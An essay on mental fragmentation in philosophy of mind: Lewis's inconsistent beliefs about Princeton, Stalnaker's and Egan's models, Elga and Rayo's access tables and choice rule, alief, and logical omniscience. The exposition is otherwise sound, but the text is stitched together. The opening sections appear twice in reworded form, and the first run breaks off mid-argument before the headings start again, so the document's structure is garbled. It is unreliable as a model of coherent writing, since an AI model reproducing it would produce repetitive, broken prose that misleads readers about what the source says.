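# Fragmented Belief: Can Separate Bodies of Belief Stand In for Global Consistency?

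## The idea that a mind can hold several separate bodies of belief

Mental fragmentation is the thesis that a person has several separate bodies of belief, each consistent in itself, which guide behaviour in different situations. Philosophers discuss it in the philosophy of mind and in epistemology, the theory of knowledge and rational belief. Its defenders use it to explain how people can hold beliefs that contradict one another and still reason sensibly about most things.

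The best-known example comes from David Lewis's *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), which describes his own beliefs about Princeton. He used to think that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel, where "roughly" meant to within 20 degrees.

Lewis's three beliefs are that the street runs roughly east–west, that the railway runs roughly north–south, and that the two are roughly parallel. Any two of these could be true together, since the street and railway could run at right angles, both run east–west, or both run north–south. All three cannot be true, because a street within 20 degrees of east–west and a railway within 20 degrees of north–south differ in direction by at least 50 degrees, and Lewis's "roughly parallel" allows only 20.

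### Consistency, closure and explosion

An agent's beliefs are globally consistent if they could all be true together. Lewis's beliefs were not, and presumably almost nobody's are. On its own, this inconsistency looks like a minor fault, no worse than believing something false.

The problem gets worse in combination with closure, the property of believing everything that follows logically from what one believes. Nobody has this property completely, but beliefs are useful because people have it to some extent. For example, someone who believes that the last train leaves at eleven and that it is now midnight should also believe that the last train has gone. But classical logic includes a rule called explosion, which says that a contradiction entails every statement. Lewis's first two beliefs together entail that the street and the railway are not parallel, and his third is that they are. It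 follows from the third that either they are parallel or Princeton is in Ohio, because an either-or statement is true whenever one of its halves is. But they are not parallel, so Princeton is in Ohio. The same argument works for any other statement.

A person whose beliefs were inconsistent and closed under classical entailment would believe everything, which Lewis plainly did not. Some logicians, whose work was the target of his paper, proposed to avoid such results by weakening logic so that a contradiction no longer entails statements irrelevant to it. Lewis preferred to keep classical logic and revise the account of how people hold beliefs.

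### Why one map will not do

The picture he wanted to change is built into the standard tools. One of them represents belief by possible worlds, or complete ways things might be. A person's belief state is the set of worlds they have not ruled out. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing*, a critical article on the fragmentation view, quotes the definition in Robert Stalnaker's *Inquiry* (1984), on which to believe something is to be in a belief state that contains no world in which it is false. It follows that belief is closed under entailment. If P is true in every world of the set, and Q is true wherever P is, then Q is also true in every world of the set. By the same reasoning, the model implies that everyone is logically omniscient, meaning that they believe every logical truth and every consequence of what they believe.

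The other common tool is credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. A coherent credence function assigns a credence to every statement and obeys the laws of probability.

Andy Egan, in *Fragmented Models of Belief* (2021), calls both of these unified models. A unified model uses a single body of belief to explain everything an agent does at any given time, so far as belief explains it. The philosopher Frank Ramsey described belief as a "map by which we steer", and on a unified model there is one map, always in use. Lai (2025), in *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox*, points out that epistemic logic, Bayesian epistemology and decision theory share this assumption.

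No such map can represent Lewis's beliefs, because all three are not true together in any possible world. The set of worlds that should represent him is therefore empty. Every statement is trivially true throughout an empty set, so explosion returns and he counts as believing everything. Credences don't represent him well either. At most two of the three statements are true in any possible arrangement of the town, so a coherent agent's credences in them add up to at most 2. If spread evenly, that allows at most two thirds for each, which describes someone who is unsure about all three.

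Lewis reported only his beliefs, so Egan supplies behaviour to go with them. Suppose that, when asked which way is north, Lewis points at right angles to the street when he is on Nassau Street, but along the tracks when he is on the train. Wherever he is, he treats the street and railway as parallel and walks at right angles to them to get from one to the other. A theorist could keep a single map by deleting one belief, such as the belief that the railway runs north–south, but would then wrongly predict that Lewis points across the tracks when he is on the train.

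A bolder repair is to keep one map and allow it to be inconsistent, for instance by adding "impossible worlds" in which contradictions hold. Egan's reply to this seems to me the most important argument for the fragmentation view, more important than the example.

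## The idea that a mind can hold several separate bodies of belief

In the philosophy of mind and epistemology, mental fragmentation is the thesis that a person's beliefs are divided into several separate bodies, each consistent in itself, with different bodies guiding behaviour in different situations. Its defenders use it to explain how people can hold contradictory beliefs and still reason sensibly about most things.

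The best-known example is David Lewis's account, in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), of what he used to believe about Princeton, where he taught philosophy. He thought that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees.

Lewis believed that a street ran roughly east–west, that a railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Any two of these beliefs could be true together, but not all three. If the street and the railway both ran east–west, both ran north–south, or lay at right angles, two of the beliefs would be true and the third false. By "roughly", Lewis means within 20 degrees. A street within 20 degrees of east–west and a railway within 20 degrees of north–south differ in direction by at least 50 degrees, so they cannot be roughly parallel.

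### Consistency, closure and explosion

A set of beliefs is consistent if all its members could be true together. An agent is globally consistent if this holds for everything the agent believes. Lewis was not globally consistent, and presumably almost no one is. On its own, this inconsistency looks like a minor fault, no worse than believing something false.

The problem gets worse in combination with closure, the property of believing everything that follows logically from what one believes. Nobody fully has this property, but beliefs are useful because people have it to some degree. Someone who believes that the last train leaves at eleven and that it is now midnight should also believe that the last train has gone. But in classical logic a contradiction entails every statement, a rule called explosion. Lewis's first two beliefs together entail that the street and the railway are not parallel,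 and his third is that they are. If they are parallel, then either they are parallel or Princeton is in Ohio, because an either-or statement is true whenever one of its halves is. But they are not parallel, so Princeton is in Ohio. The same reasoning would lead to any other statement.

A person whose beliefs were inconsistent and closed under logical consequence would therefore believe everything. Lewis had inconsistent beliefs but plainly did not believe everything. The logicians he was arguing against proposed weakening logic so that a contradiction no longer entails statements irrelevant to it. Lewis preferred to keep classical logic and revise the account of the believer.

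### Why one map will not do

The standard tools for representing belief assume that picture. One of them represents a person's belief state as the set of possible worlds, or complete ways things might be, that the person has not ruled out. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing*, a critical article on the fragmentation view, quotes the definition from Robert Stalnaker's book *Inquiry* (1984), on which to believe something is to be in a belief state that contains no world in which it is false. Closure follows, because if P is true in every world of the set, and Q is true wherever P is, then Q is also true in every world of the set. By the same reasoning, the model makes everyone logically omniscient, meaning that they believe every logical truth and every consequence of their beliefs.

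The other common tool is credence, a degree of belief expressed as a number from 0 to 1. A coherent credence function assigns a number to every statement so that these numbers obey the laws of probability.

Andy Egan, in *Fragmented Models of Belief* (2021), calls both of these unified models. A unified model uses a single body of belief to explain everything an agent does at a given time that belief can explain. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had described belief as a "map by which we steer", and on a unified model there is one map, always in use. Lai points out in *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox* (2025) that the same assumption runs through epistemic logic, Bayesian epistemology and decision theory.

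No such map can represent Lewis's beliefs. There is no possible world in which all three are true, so the set of worlds that should represent him is empty. Every statement is trivially true throughout an empty set, so explosion returns and he counts as believing everything. Credences don't represent him well either. At most two of the three statements are true in any possible arrangement of the town, so a coherent agent's credences in them add up to at most 2. Spread evenly, that is two thirds each, which describes someone who is unsure of each statement.

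Lewis reported his beliefs but said little about his behaviour, so Egan supplies some. Suppose that when someone asks him which way is north, Lewis points at right angles to the street if he is on Nassau Street, and along the tracks if he is on the train. Wherever he is, he treats the street and the railway as parallel and walks at right angles to them to get from one to the other. A theorist who deleted one belief to keep a single consistent map, say the belief that the railway runs north–south, would wrongly predict that Lewis points across the tracks when he is on the train.

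A bolder repair keeps one map and lets it be inconsistent, for instance by adding "impossible worlds" in which contradictions hold. Egan replies that Lewis does not act like someone who thinks Princeton has an impossible geometry, and it is hard even to say what such a person would do. Lewis acts on one sensible picture of the town in some situations and on a different sensible picture in others. Allowing inconsistency doesn't explain this pattern, so the problem must be the assumption of a single map.

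Another way out is to say that Lewis changed his mind every time he walked from the street to the station. Stalnaker allowed that this could happen but thought it need not. A person sitting on the train is already disposed to answer differently on Nassau Street, just as a glass on the shelf is already fragile. The person has both belief states at once, and different situations bring them out.

### What the view claims

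The fragmentation view compares a mind's beliefs to an atlas rather than a single map, an image that Egan takes from the philosopher Seth Yalcin. A fragment is an internally consistent body of belief that guides behaviour in some situations and not in others. In the version that goes back to Lewis and Stalnaker, each fragment is also closed under logical consequence. An agent is in a fragmented state when their beliefs are divided into two or more fragments that may contradict each other. The situation and the task at hand determine which fragment guides behaviour, and a contradiction between fragments can last as long as nothing brings them together.

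Lewis's beliefs were split into two fragments. One held that the street runs east–west, and the other that the railway runs north–south. Both included the belief that the street and railway are parallel, so that belief was always available. Each fragment also contained everything its beliefs implied, so the first included the conclusion that the railway runs east–west, which contradicts the second. Neither contained the conjunction of all three beliefs, because drawing that conclusion would take premises from both fragments, and Lewis never reasoned from a mixture.

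A list of the man's fragments does not fully describe him, because someone else could have the same two maps but use the street map on the train and the railway map on the street. Egan therefore pairs each fragment with the circumstances and kinds of behaviour in which it operates. Elga and Rayo's *Fragmentation and information access* (2019) does much the same with access tables. These pair each choice condition, a type of situation that calls on the agent to answer or act, with the information the agent can use in it.

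The three beliefs alone also do not settle how they are divided into fragments. In *Against fragmentation*, Norby retells the story with different street names and puts the first two beliefs in one fragment and the belief about parallels in another. This division is just as consistent, but it describes a man with different habits. Norby concludes that talk of fragments merely restates such habits in figurative language. Any defender of the view has to answer this objection.

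Defenders disagree about how strong the view should be. Lewis said only that he was "inclined to think" that every fragment is closed under the whole of classical logic, and he admitted that this would need a strenuous defense. Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, treat fragments as separate data structures in memory and do not require a fragment to contain all the consequences of its contents. When one structure comes to hold both P and not-P, a revision process starts removing the conflict, but it need not start when P and not-P are in different structures. This is more plausible for humans, but it commits them to a claim about how memory works, on which Elga and Rayo deliberately stay neutral.

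Fragments can also be merged, which means combining their contents and resolving any conflict between them. Lewis eventually did this and concluded that the street and the railway both run roughly northeast–southwest. If he had kept one fragment and discarded the other, he would have been wrong whichever he kept. Of his earlier beliefs about their directions, he kept only the one both fragments shared, that the street and the railway are roughly parallel.

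### From 1982 to the present

Three philosophers popularised the idea in the 1980s, each while working on a different problem. Lewis wanted to explain how a body of information can contain a contradiction without containing every proposition. Stalnaker wanted to defend the possible-worlds account of belief against the objection that people are not logically omniscient. Cherniak argued in *Rationality and the structure of human memory* (1983) that philosophers had tacitly assumed an idealised memory. He held that nobody can judge whether a person acts rationally without a theory of how realistic memory is organised, including the trade-offs of dividing beliefs into compartments. He developed the theme in *Minimal Rationality* (1986).

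Egan's earlier paper *Seeing and Believing* (2008) turned from whether people are fragmented to whether they might be better off that way. Borgoni, Kindermann and Onofri's *The Fragmented Mind* (2021), the first collection of essays on the subject, has fourteen chapters, including Egan's survey and the papers by Elga and Rayo and by Bendaña and Mandelbaum. Egan wrote that questions about the rationality of fragmented beliefs had received very little attention at that point.

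Elga and Rayo's *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2022) sets out a decision theory in which rational people often follow trains of thought that make their minds more unified, but need not be logically omniscient. Lai has applied fragmentation to the preface paradox, in which an author believes every sentence in her book and also believes that the book contains a mistake. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience* (2026), finds fragmentation more promising than impossible worlds but calls it "a crude simplification", because people who can combine two or three facts often fail to combine seven or eight.

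### Three claims and what would support them

Much of the literature conflates claims that need different support. One is that people's beliefs are in fact fragmented. Everyday cases like Nassau Street support this claim, since they show behaviour that a single body of belief cannot explain. But Lewis's story is one man's recollection, and no number of such stories would show how common fragmentation is or whether anything in memory corresponds to it. Formal models can show that the description is coherent and make it precise enough to yield predictions that might fail, which experiments can then test. Bendaña and Mandelbaum set out the rival predictions. If all beliefs form one web, a new belief should lead people to resolve any conflicts with it, and irrelevant changes of context should not affect what they recall. If beliefs are fragmented, people should readily store conflicting information,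 and an irrelevant change of context should be enough to change their answers.

Even if people's beliefs are fragmented, it is a further claim that fragmentation can be rational, since people are also subject to optical illusions. Egan (2008) argues that fragmentation can keep an error or contradiction in one fragment from affecting reasoning and action elsewhere. Someone with an unreliable way of forming beliefs may do better to keep the resulting beliefs separate than to let them spread by inference. Lai goes further and holds that the demand for consistency presupposes a unified mind, so that it does not bind ordinary people, and that the modest author's beliefs therefore remain consistent. That last step does not follow, because beliefs can be inconsistent even when the demand for consistency does not apply to them. Arguments from sure loss against the rationality of fragmentation depend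 on whether a fragmented agent will accept a set of bets or trades that are each attractive when offered but together guarantee a loss.

The boldest claim is that fragmentation can substitute for global consistency while requiring little computation. Checking a large body of beliefs for contradictions takes a lot of computation, and checking several small ones may take far less. Counting the computations would show whether it does. Logics that tolerate contradictions can show how to keep conflicting information in separate parts without letting a contradiction imply everything. Neither the count nor the logics would settle the claim, because a person still has to pick the right fragment for each situation, and some decisions require two fragments at once. People could be fragmented, and even rational to be so, while these extra tasks used up the computation saved.

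Language models offer another way to study fragmented belief. An experimenter can ask the same model one question in thousands of different contexts, which is impossible with a person, and see whether its answers conflict. Conflicting answers could be noise, so evidence of fragments would require a stable pattern in which each kind of context brings out its own consistent set of answers.

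## Everyday cases and the access table

Much of the everyday evidence for fragmentation, unlike Lewis's beliefs about Princeton, involves no contradiction. It comes from people who can use a piece of information in one situation but not in another. Elga and Rayo compare this to using a phone book. In the early 1980s, computer hackers prized "reverse" phone books, which list entries by number instead of name. A hacker who had only a number could find the owner's name, call, and use the name to gain the owner's trust. An ordinary phone book contained the same information, but finding the name in it could require reading hundreds of pages.

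### Four cases that no single credence fits

Jack rarely sees his neighbour Beatrice Ogden, who lives in flat 23-H. If someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately says she is the person in 23-H. If someone asks who lives in 23-H, he groans and says he knows, but can't come up with the name.

On a unified model, Jack has a single credence in the statement that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, and has it before anyone asks him anything. Because that statement answers both questions, he should be able to answer both if his credence is high and neither if it is low. If it is middling, he should hesitate over both. No single credence would let him answer only one.

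Egan describes a similar gap between recognising something and recalling it. Lucille hesitates and says she doesn't know when asked to name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*. When asked whether the name was "Gretl", she says, "Yes, of course." A credence function spread over many names explains why she can't answer the open question, but it gives "Gretl" too low a credence to explain her confident yes. If her credence were concentrated on "Gretl", she should have been able to answer the open question too. Calling her confused doesn't help, since she has no conflicting opinion about the name.

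A defender of the unified model could reply that the second question gave Lucille new evidence, because people who suggest a name often have a reason to. But a stranger could ask in the same tone whether the child was called "Heidi", and Lucille would presumably say no, so her confidence must come mostly from something she already had.

The third case happened to a friend of Egan's from graduate school. The friend was watching a film on television during a thunderstorm when the power failed. The friend decided to check email instead, went upstairs and tried to switch on the computer, which did not work. Egan imagines the friend slapping their forehead and looking round to see if anyone had noticed.

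The friend went upstairs deliberately and for a purpose, so a theorist would want to explain this by a high credence that the computer would work. But if someone had stopped the friend on the stairs and asked whether the computer needed electricity, the friend would have said "Yeah, duh." Suppose we give the friend a credence of 0.95 in each of three statements: that the power to the house is out, that the computer therefore has no power, and that it needs power to work. The computer can work only if at least one of these is false, so a coherent credence that it will work is at most 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.15. Someone might still climb the stairs on a 15 per cent chance, but they would not be embarrassed when the computer failed to turn on. The friend was embarrassed, which shows that they were not taking a gamble.

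Elga and Rayo describe a witness to a crime who has conflicting information. She would confidently pick men with thin, bearded faces out of police line-ups, but would just as confidently help a sketch artist draw a fat, beardless face. Suppose she is now at home and not thinking about the crime. A high credence that the criminal had a beard gives the wrong prediction for the sketch, and a low one gives the wrong prediction for the line-up. A credence of 0.5 gives the wrong prediction for both, because someone that unsure would waver or refuse to commit herself.

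It is not enough to say that she is confused, or that she believes both that the man had a beard and that he did not. Elga and Rayo, drawing on Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, imagine another witness with the pattern swapped, who picks beardless men out of line-ups and helps the artist draw bearded ones. Both descriptions fit him as well as they fit her, yet the police would get opposite results from the two witnesses. As with Lewis's two maps, an adequate description has to include which situation brings out which face.

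Elga and Rayo invented Jack and the witness, and Egan invented Lucille, so these cases don't show how often such lapses happen. Egan calls failures like the friend's "ubiquitous", and most readers can recall one of their own. But people remember these lapses because they are embarrassing, and don't notice the many times they used what they knew.

### Building the table

An access table records what the single credence leaves out. These rows come from the tables of three of the people above, and each full table would have many more.

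| Person | Choice condition | Information available |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | Someone gives a name and asks for the flat | Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H |
| Jack | Someone gives the flat and asks for a name | Nothing relevant |
| Lucille | Someone asks whether the name was "Gretl" | The youngest child is Gretl |
| Lucille | Someone asks what the name was | Nothing relevant |
| Witness | She looks at a line-up | The criminal had a thin, bearded face |
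| Witness | She works with a sketch artist | The criminal had a fat, beardless face |

Exchanging the witness's two entries gives the table for the swapped witness. The information in a row need not be true, and the person need not have stored it in that form. Elga and Rayo borrow an analogy from the logician Rohit Parikh, in which a customer who wants a book quickly doesn't care whether the shop had it in stock or printed it to order. The table records only the information a person can use immediately. To be useful, it must also group situations into fairly broad types, since a table with a separate row for every situation would just list the person's behaviour.

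A table predicts actions only in combination with what the person wants. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* puts a coherent credence function in each row and adds the fragmented choice rule: in condition c, a person should choose the act with the highest expected utility by the credences in row c. In its simplest form, the expected utility of an act a is

EU_c(a) = Σ P_c(w) × U(a, w),

where w ranges over the ways the world might be, P_c(w) is the credence that row c gives to w, and U(a, w) is how much the person values the result of doing a in w. If a table has only one row, this is ordinary decision theory.

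Elga and Rayo's example is the crossword entry _ _ _ _ M T. Two solvers both know the word "dreamt" and how to spell it, but only one fills in the blanks. The other is stuck, though if someone had told her that "dreamt" is an English word ending in MT, she might well have thought she already knew that. In her access table, her credence that the word is spelled D-R-E-A-M-T is high when "dreamt" is on her mind and low when it is not.

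Suppose she gains 10 points for a correct completion, loses 1 for a wrong one and scores nothing for a blank. With "dreamt" on her mind, her credence that D-R-E-A is correct is 0.95. Writing those letters then has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1 = 9.45 points, so she should write them. Without it, her credence is 0.02, and writing them has an expected value of 0.02 × 10 − 0.98 × 1 = −0.78 points. Unless another answer looks more promising, she should leave the blanks empty. By the choice rule, she is rational in both cases.

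A unified model can't reproduce this. Writing the letters is worthwhile whenever her credence is above 1/11, or about 0.09. Any single credence is on one side of that threshold, so she would write them in both conditions or in neither. If she held the average of her two credences, 0.485, she would write them every time.

### Values in the rows, and the wrong row

The solver's values were the same in both conditions, but Elga and Rayo note that values could also vary. A row could hold a credence function and a value function, or a set of such pairs for someone whose credences or values are imprecise. In Egan's *Comments on Elga and Rayo, "Fragmentation and Logical Omniscience"* (2021), a person deciding whether to eat a cake considers only how delicious it is and not their health. Eating the cake has the highest expected utility by the values in that row.

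Egan points out that the person may still have gone wrong, because those were not the right values to apply. The same can happen with information. A parent who has forgotten a promise to collect the children from school may maximise expected utility by carrying on working, but should have remembered the promise. The choice rule takes the active row as given, so it can't be used to criticise someone for using the wrong one. By this rule, Egan's friend was perfectly rational to go upstairs and turn on the computer.

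Varying the values also makes the tables harder to test. Suppose the stuck solver's credence is 0.95 in both conditions, but a wrong answer matters far more to her in one of them, as if it lost her 200 points. In that condition, writing the letters has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 200 = −0.5, so she again leaves the squares empty. We can't tell from her blank crossword whether she lacked the word or feared a mistake. Other behaviour might tell us, such as whether she could say the word aloud when nothing was at stake. Egan worries that a theorist who can adjust values as well as credences could fit a table to almost anything a person does.

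### From rows to beliefs

The table does not make clear whether Jack believes that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H. A natural proposal is that a person believes something if it is in at least one row. Stalnaker relied on a principle like this for belief, and Lewis tentatively accepted one for knowledge. Elga and Rayo reject it because of cases like the stuck solver's. When "dreamt" is not on her mind, her credence that it is spelled D-R-E-A-M-T is 0.02, so by the laws of probability her credence that it is not spelled that way is 0.98. If one row were enough, she would be confident both that the word is spelled that way and that it isn't.

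Requiring every row to contain the information fails too. The solver would then not count as confident of how to spell "dreamt", although she spells it correctly whenever she writes it in an essay. She is confident of the spelling, but she can't bring the word to mind while looking at the crossword.

Elga and Rayo think no simple principle connects rows of the access table to beliefs, and they offer a rule of thumb instead. Each ordinary belief goes with a cluster of dispositions. In an example they borrow from Schwitzgebel, someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will tend to say so, look there when they want one, offer one to a thirsty guest and be surprised to find none. We can appropriately say that a fragmented person has a belief if their access table predicts enough of the dispositions that go with it.

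By this standard Jack probably believes that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, since he could address a letter to her and would insist that he knew the name all along. The witness has no clear belief either way about the beard. Elga and Rayo don't say how much is enough, so some cases will have no definite answer. The rule also affects whether fragments count as bodies of belief, because information can guide someone's behaviour in one kind of situation without the person as a whole believing it.

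### Knowing how

Some rows in an access table differ in what the person does to give an answer, not in what they are asked. Elga and Rayo describe a patient known as D.F., who has visual agnosia, a disorder in which people can see but can't recognise or describe the shapes in front of them. When experimenters showed her a slot cut at an angle, she was very poor at reporting the angle or turning a card to match it, but when asked to post the card through the slot, she did so without error. She also couldn't report the width of a rectangular block, but she opened her finger and thumb to the right distance before picking it up. Her access table would list the angle of the slot under the condition "post the card" and nothing under "show the angle".

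Healthy people show the same pattern. Many can't say whether they loop the lace round their right thumb when they tie their shoes unless they mime the action. Competent cyclists typically start a right turn by steering left, although most would say the opposite if they had to explain it. Philosophers disagree about whether knowing how to do something is just knowing certain facts. Elga and Rayo suggest that the difference between knowing how and knowing facts might be whether the information is available for acting or for telling.

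These cases are weaker evidence for fragmented belief than the witness case. Visual processes that most people would hesitate to call belief may guide D.F.'s hand, so Elga and Rayo have good reason to write of "information" here. The cyclist's case is closer to Lewis's, because the cyclist's steering and explanation fit opposite accounts of how to turn, but it too depends on counting a motor habit as information about bicycles.

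### Beliefs that come and go

Jack might have no belief about who lives in 23-H and acquire one as soon as someone mentions Beatrice Ogden, just as Lewis might have changed his mind between the street and the station. Elga and Rayo ask what in Jack's earlier state of mind made the answer come so easily. If nothing did, then his memories were not part of his state of mind, which is hard to accept. If he had a memory that became a belief when he recalled it, then a theory of his mind has to include which memories he can recall in which conditions, and an access table contains that information.

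Rowbottom's *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?* develops the idea in more detail. It gives a person a separate degree of belief in a statement for each body of background information, and only the degree that matches their current information is active. One example is Schwitzgebel's character Kaipeng, who sincerely argues, as the Stoics did, that death is not bad, but trembles on the battlefield. His degree of belief that death is bad could be 0.1 when he thinks death is remote and 0.9 when he thinks it imminent. Moods could also change a person's degree of belief, as with a man who is sure that God exists when a child is born but not when the church gossips have invaded his house.

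Schwitzgebel objects that a person has a general attitude even while thinking about something else, and that conflicting attitudes can show themselves at the same moment. Rowbottom replies to the first objection that only particular triggers change the degrees of belief, which can be stable the rest of the time. To the second, he replies that people may be wrong about how strongly they believe things, and that rapid alternation would be very hard to tell from a simultaneous conflict. He claims only that his account is a serious possibility for some cases.

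Rowbottom's version is closer to an access table than it first appears. The inactive degrees of belief are there all along, so a full list pairing each one with the information that activates it would look much like such a table. His version also isn't a coherent unified model of Jack. If a single coherent credence function covered both questions, Jack would have to treat the mere fact that someone had asked about 23-H as evidence that Beatrice Ogden didn't live there.

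The idea is harder to defend when two bodies of information seem to be active at once. Egan adapts an example from Stalnaker in which Ron plays chess expertly while giving his classmates sincere but terrible advice about their own games. Even if Ron's beliefs switch back and forth too fast for anyone to notice, the good ones always coincide with his moves and the bad ones with his advice. A theory that included this regularity would again be pairing information with kinds of behaviour.

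### In-between belief

Schwitzgebel thinks that in many such cases the person neither fully believes the statement nor simply fails to believe it. His main example is Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent, yet is more surprised by an excellent essay from a black student than from a white one. He compares her to a computer that is stable except after a print job, which is described more accurately by saying when it crashes than by saying whether it is stable. Moore (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, rejects Schwitzgebel's theory of belief but agrees that it is natural to say such people believe the statement in some respects and not in others.

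This view is more compatible with the access table than opposed to it, and Elga and Rayo's rule of thumb for belief comes largely from Schwitzgebel. The two approaches differ on what form the detailed description should take. Each row of an access table is a consistent picture of the world, so we can combine it with the person's desires to predict choices that nobody has observed. For example, if the witness saw a line-up of only clean-shaven men, we would expect her to say that the criminal was not there.

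That advantage depends on the person's behaviour dividing neatly, and Juliet's doesn't. She sometimes tries to interpret black students' comments especially generously, and she recoils from blatant racism. Schwitzgebel holds that a person's dispositions can split in many ways, and if Juliet's split differently in every classroom, an accurate table would need too many rows to predict anything new. Fragments would explain her better than a list of her reactions only if those reactions were regular enough.

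### Alief

Gendler (2007), in *Alief and Belief*, proposes that some behaviour comes from a separate kind of mental state called alief, a linked set of representations, feelings and behaviours triggered by something in the person or their surroundings. Beliefs lead to action by combining with desires, whereas an alief sets off behaviour directly. Visitors to a glass walkway 4,000 feet above the floor of the Grand Canyon believe it will hold, or they wouldn't step onto it, but some cling to the sides. In Gendler's terms, the visitors who cling believe they are safe but alieve they are in danger.

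Gendler also once left her wallet at home in New Haven and borrowed cash from a friend in Baltimore. While explaining that she didn't have her wallet, she searched her bag for it to put the money in. She had not forgotten where the wallet was, since she was talking about it at that moment, and she wasn't searching in case it was there.

Critics doubt that a new kind of state is necessary. Kwong (2012) argues in *Resisting Aliefs* that ordinary beliefs and desires can fully explain many of Gendler's examples. Schwitzgebel argues that habits respond to evidence more than Gendler allows. For example, someone who starts parking in a new place soon sets off in the right direction after work without thinking about it.

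Even if aliefs exist, they don't explain the cases at the start of this section. Jack and Lucille can't produce a name, but they have no automatic reaction competing with what they believe. The witness gives the police two considered answers, neither out of habit. Egan's friend may have gone upstairs partly out of habit, but did so as part of a plan to check email.

Aliefs suit the walkway case better than an access table does. If a visitor's active row contained the information that the glass was about to break, she would go back to solid ground at once under the choice rule, but she keeps walking and holds on tight. Elga and Rayo think a simple table fits Gendler's search for her wallet, but they accept that tables may not suit reactions that are fleeting or that no combination of information and desires would make reasonable.

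### One store or several

None of these cases shows what produces the pattern. An ordinary phone book is a single, consistent body of information listed in one order. Jack's memory could be like that, with one record of Beatrice Ogden that he can find by her name but not by her flat number. Lucille could have one record of Gretl that she recalls when she hears the name but not when she is asked the open question. The tables describe both people correctly, but neither case requires two separate bodies of belief. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* treats fragmentation and the processing of representations as distinct explanations of limited access. On a processing account, a person could have a single stock of information and sometimes fail to get the answer out of it.

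Elga and Rayo stay neutral about the mechanism, but Schwarz considers it "the heart of the problem". When he fails to see that his chess move allows an easy checkmate, he thinks he has failed to retrieve information he already has, and that understanding this failure requires a model of how people store and retrieve what they know. Crediting him with belief in some impossible position where the move is safe does not help, in his view.

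The witness is harder to explain with a single consistent record, because she gives two incompatible descriptions of one man. But she may have only one vague impression in memory, which she fills out one way when answering the sketch artist's questions and another way when looking at the faces in the line-up. To tell these possibilities apart, an experimenter would have to control what people learned and in what situation.

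## Whether fragments explain failures to see logical consequences

The stuck crossword solver could not bring one fact to mind. People also miss consequences of facts they can bring to mind. A student may know the axioms of arithmetic but not know whether a theorem they entail is true. Stalnaker especially needed to explain such failures, because they should be impossible on his account of belief.

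### Why the standard models make everyone omniscient

A mathematical truth is true in every possible world, so on the possible-worlds model a child who believes anything believes every mathematical truth. Much the same holds for credences. If P entails Q, then Q is true in every world where P is true, so Q must be at least as probable as P, however long the proof. Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, apply this to Andrew Wiles. Assuming that Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the axioms of arithmetic, a coherent Wiles who was certain of the axioms would have been certain of the theorem long before he proved it in the 1990s.

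Stalnaker could not treat this as a technical error, because it follows from his view of what belief is. He held, roughly, that a person believes P when they are in a state that they would be in, under optimal conditions, only if P were true. If P entails Q, then a state that occurs under those conditions only when P is true also occurs under them only when Q is true, so anyone who believes P believes Q.

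*Fragmentation and logical omniscience* opens with a case in which assuming logical omniscience leads to terrible advice. Professor Moriarty will explode a bomb unless Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon. Experienced logicians need hours to solve it, Watson has never thought about it, and noon is seconds away. But Moriarty has accidentally left a note with the answer within easy reach. Obviously Watson may look at the note.

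Standard Bayesian decision theory forbids looking, because the answer is a logical truth and Watson's credence in it is therefore already 1. Suppose he would lose a million units of value in the explosion and one unit by looking. Giving the answer without looking has an expected value of 0, and looking has an expected value of −1. If his credence in his best guess were 0.1, as a real person's might be, guessing would have an expected value of −900,000 and he should look. One could object that a fully rational Watson would know the answer. Elga and Rayo reply that looking is still, in a sense, the smart thing for someone of his abilities to do, and they want a decision theory that captures this.

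### Why one loosened credence function is not enough

Letting Watson's credences be incoherent, the obvious way to let him doubt a logical truth, allows too much. Without further constraints, he can be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny, which nobody who understands the word "and" should be.

So we might require his credences to respect the obvious entailments and leave him free on the rest. Elga and Rayo give a short proof that this can't work. Let q be a credence function over sentences, and say that q respects the entailment from A to B when q(A) ≤ q(B). Take a chain of sentences A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ in which each obviously entails the next. If q respects every link, then

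q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ), and therefore q(A₁) ≤ q(Aₙ).

Many long proofs consist of small steps of this kind, so perhaps nobody would see unaided that A₁ entails Aₙ. Someone who is 0.9 confident of A₁ must still be at least 0.9 confident of Aₙ, so a requirement to respect only obvious entailments ends up covering unobvious ones too.

Incoherent credences also make choices depend on wording. Suppose someone has to press a piano key with a finger of her left hand. "Use the second finger from the left" and "use the fourth finger from the right" describe the same act, but an incoherent agent may assign them different expected values, so a theorist needs a principle for choosing between the descriptions. The same problem arises for evidence, because learning "sunny and windy" might change her credences differently from learning "windy and sunny".

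Elga and Rayo don't claim that fragmentation is the only solution. Skipper and Bjerring, for instance, keep a single credence function and restrict how it may change over time.

### Stalnaker's two-part strategy

Stalnaker's answer combines the idea of fragments with the metalinguistic strategy, which holds that a person who seems ignorant of a logical truth is really ignorant of what some sentence expresses. Schwarz gives an everyday parallel. Someone walking around in a T-shirt says he doesn't know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit. He is quite sure that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, which is the same temperature, but he doesn't know which temperature "50 degrees Fahrenheit" picks out. Similarly, on Stalnaker's view, a student who doubts a complicated tautology doesn't know that this string of symbols expresses a necessary truth. That information is contingent, since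 the symbols could have meant something else, so the student can fail to rule out possible worlds in which it is false.

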